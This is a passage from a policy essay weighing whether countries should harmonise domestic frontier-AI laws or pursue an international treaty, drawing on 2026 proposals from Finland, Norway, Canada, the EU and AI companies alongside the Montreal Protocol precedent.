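The two governments have agreed on something narrower. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington that month they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he also expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If each side then adopted the other's better methods, the two rivals would be synchronising their regulation. But exchanging methods does not reveal whether the other side uses them, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

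### The case against waiting for a treaty

A treaty could take too long. Belfield points out that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build, and expects one for AI to take similarly long. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force, even though it requires far less than inspections. Governments have no right to see test results or incident reports while they wait for a treaty.

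Governments can sometimes agree a treaty quickly. They agreed the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and it entered into force in January 1989. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes were expected, and that no great power thought its security depended on the chemicals. AI has only the first of these advantages, a small number of producers.

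A treaty that everyone will sign may also be weaker than the laws some governments would pass alone. Its negotiators would have to satisfy the most reluctant country they needed, which for frontier AI is currently the United States. They would also have little experience to draw on, because nobody yet knows which incident reports are useful or whether auditors can tell a good safety framework from a bad one. It is easier to find out through laws that governments can copy and correct than through a treaty that dozens of parliaments must ratify again after each change.

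These are reasons to act before a treaty exists, but they are not evidence that matching laws could replace one, because copying reporting duties would not let one country check another's data centres.

### The proposals of 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 drew attention to these ideas. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly that September mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

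Finland and Norway led the most specific appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The request to governments is largely a call for synchronisation, but verification by the proposed institution would probably need a treaty.

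The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China are absent. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the published list either. In Drezner's terms, this is a coalition with one very large market, the EU, and almost none of the leading developers.

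Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea with other leaders (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026), and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a safety organisation with G7 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

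The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB cannot bind its members. It recommends standards, reports on who has adopted them, and leaves legislation to each country. A similar board for technology would still rely on governments to match their rules, but it would organise that work, and governments could set it up without ratifying a treaty. It could maintain common definitions and publish a list of countries that had fallen behind, but it could not force anyone to open a data centre for inspection.

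The EU wants a broader agreement. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards (The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026)). EU leaders discussed AI again in Dublin in November and plan to discuss its governance again in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Uuk summarises Financial Times reporting that Brussels has renewed its push for a global pact because the November elections weakened Trump. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centres contributed.

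That hope may be premature. A US treaty needs a willing president and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the elections produced neither. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington is also promoting its own AI alliance (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). If both efforts continue, they could produce the rival standards that Drezner describes.

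American AI companies are less hostile to international agreements on AI than their government is. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what frontier models can do. But Constantin (2026) explains in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that both executives, like Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had earlier argued for a single body led by the United States. They could influence a standard set in Washington more easily than one negotiated at the UN.

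BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa where policy specialists favoured a coalition of middle powers, possibly led by Canada, that would go ahead without the United States. Its members could adopt matching rules on testing and reporting for any model sold in their markets, but they would have far less influence over training runs in the United States or China.

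### Whether matched laws lead to a treaty

The history of the Montreal Protocol suggests that domestic laws can build support for a treaty. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, almost a decade before the treaty. American producers that expected further regulation at home came to support international limits, partly because their foreign competitors would have to obey them too. AI developers subject to strict rules in California and the EU might likewise want those rules to apply in China.

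Matched laws would also give treaty negotiators tested wording. If a dozen countries already used one definition of an AI incident, a treaty could adopt it, and officials could use years of reports to see which parts worked. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. By matching their laws, governments could put much of both in place before negotiating anything else.

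The food-labelling case is less encouraging, because much of the demand that state laws created for a national rule came from companies that wanted a uniform and lighter one. AI companies could press for a treaty for the same reason. A treaty that capped reporting duties at today's level would be worse than none, because governments could no longer copy another country's stricter rules.

Matched laws could also remove the demand for a treaty by making the problem look solved. A minister whose country has the same frontier law as twenty others can claim that international coordination is working, even if none of those laws limits what a developer may build. There is little sign of this so far, since calls for an international body grew in 2026, the same year that Illinois joined New York in following California. But the break-ins probably explain those calls better than the laws do, and public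 attention may fade if a year passes without another serious incident.

The danger is greatest if governments match only the easiest duties and then stop. Legislators could guard against that by requiring their regulators to report regularly on activity the matched rules cannot reach, such as undeclared training runs abroad. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal calls for both common standards and an international institution, although the leaders who signed it have promised only to explore the institution.
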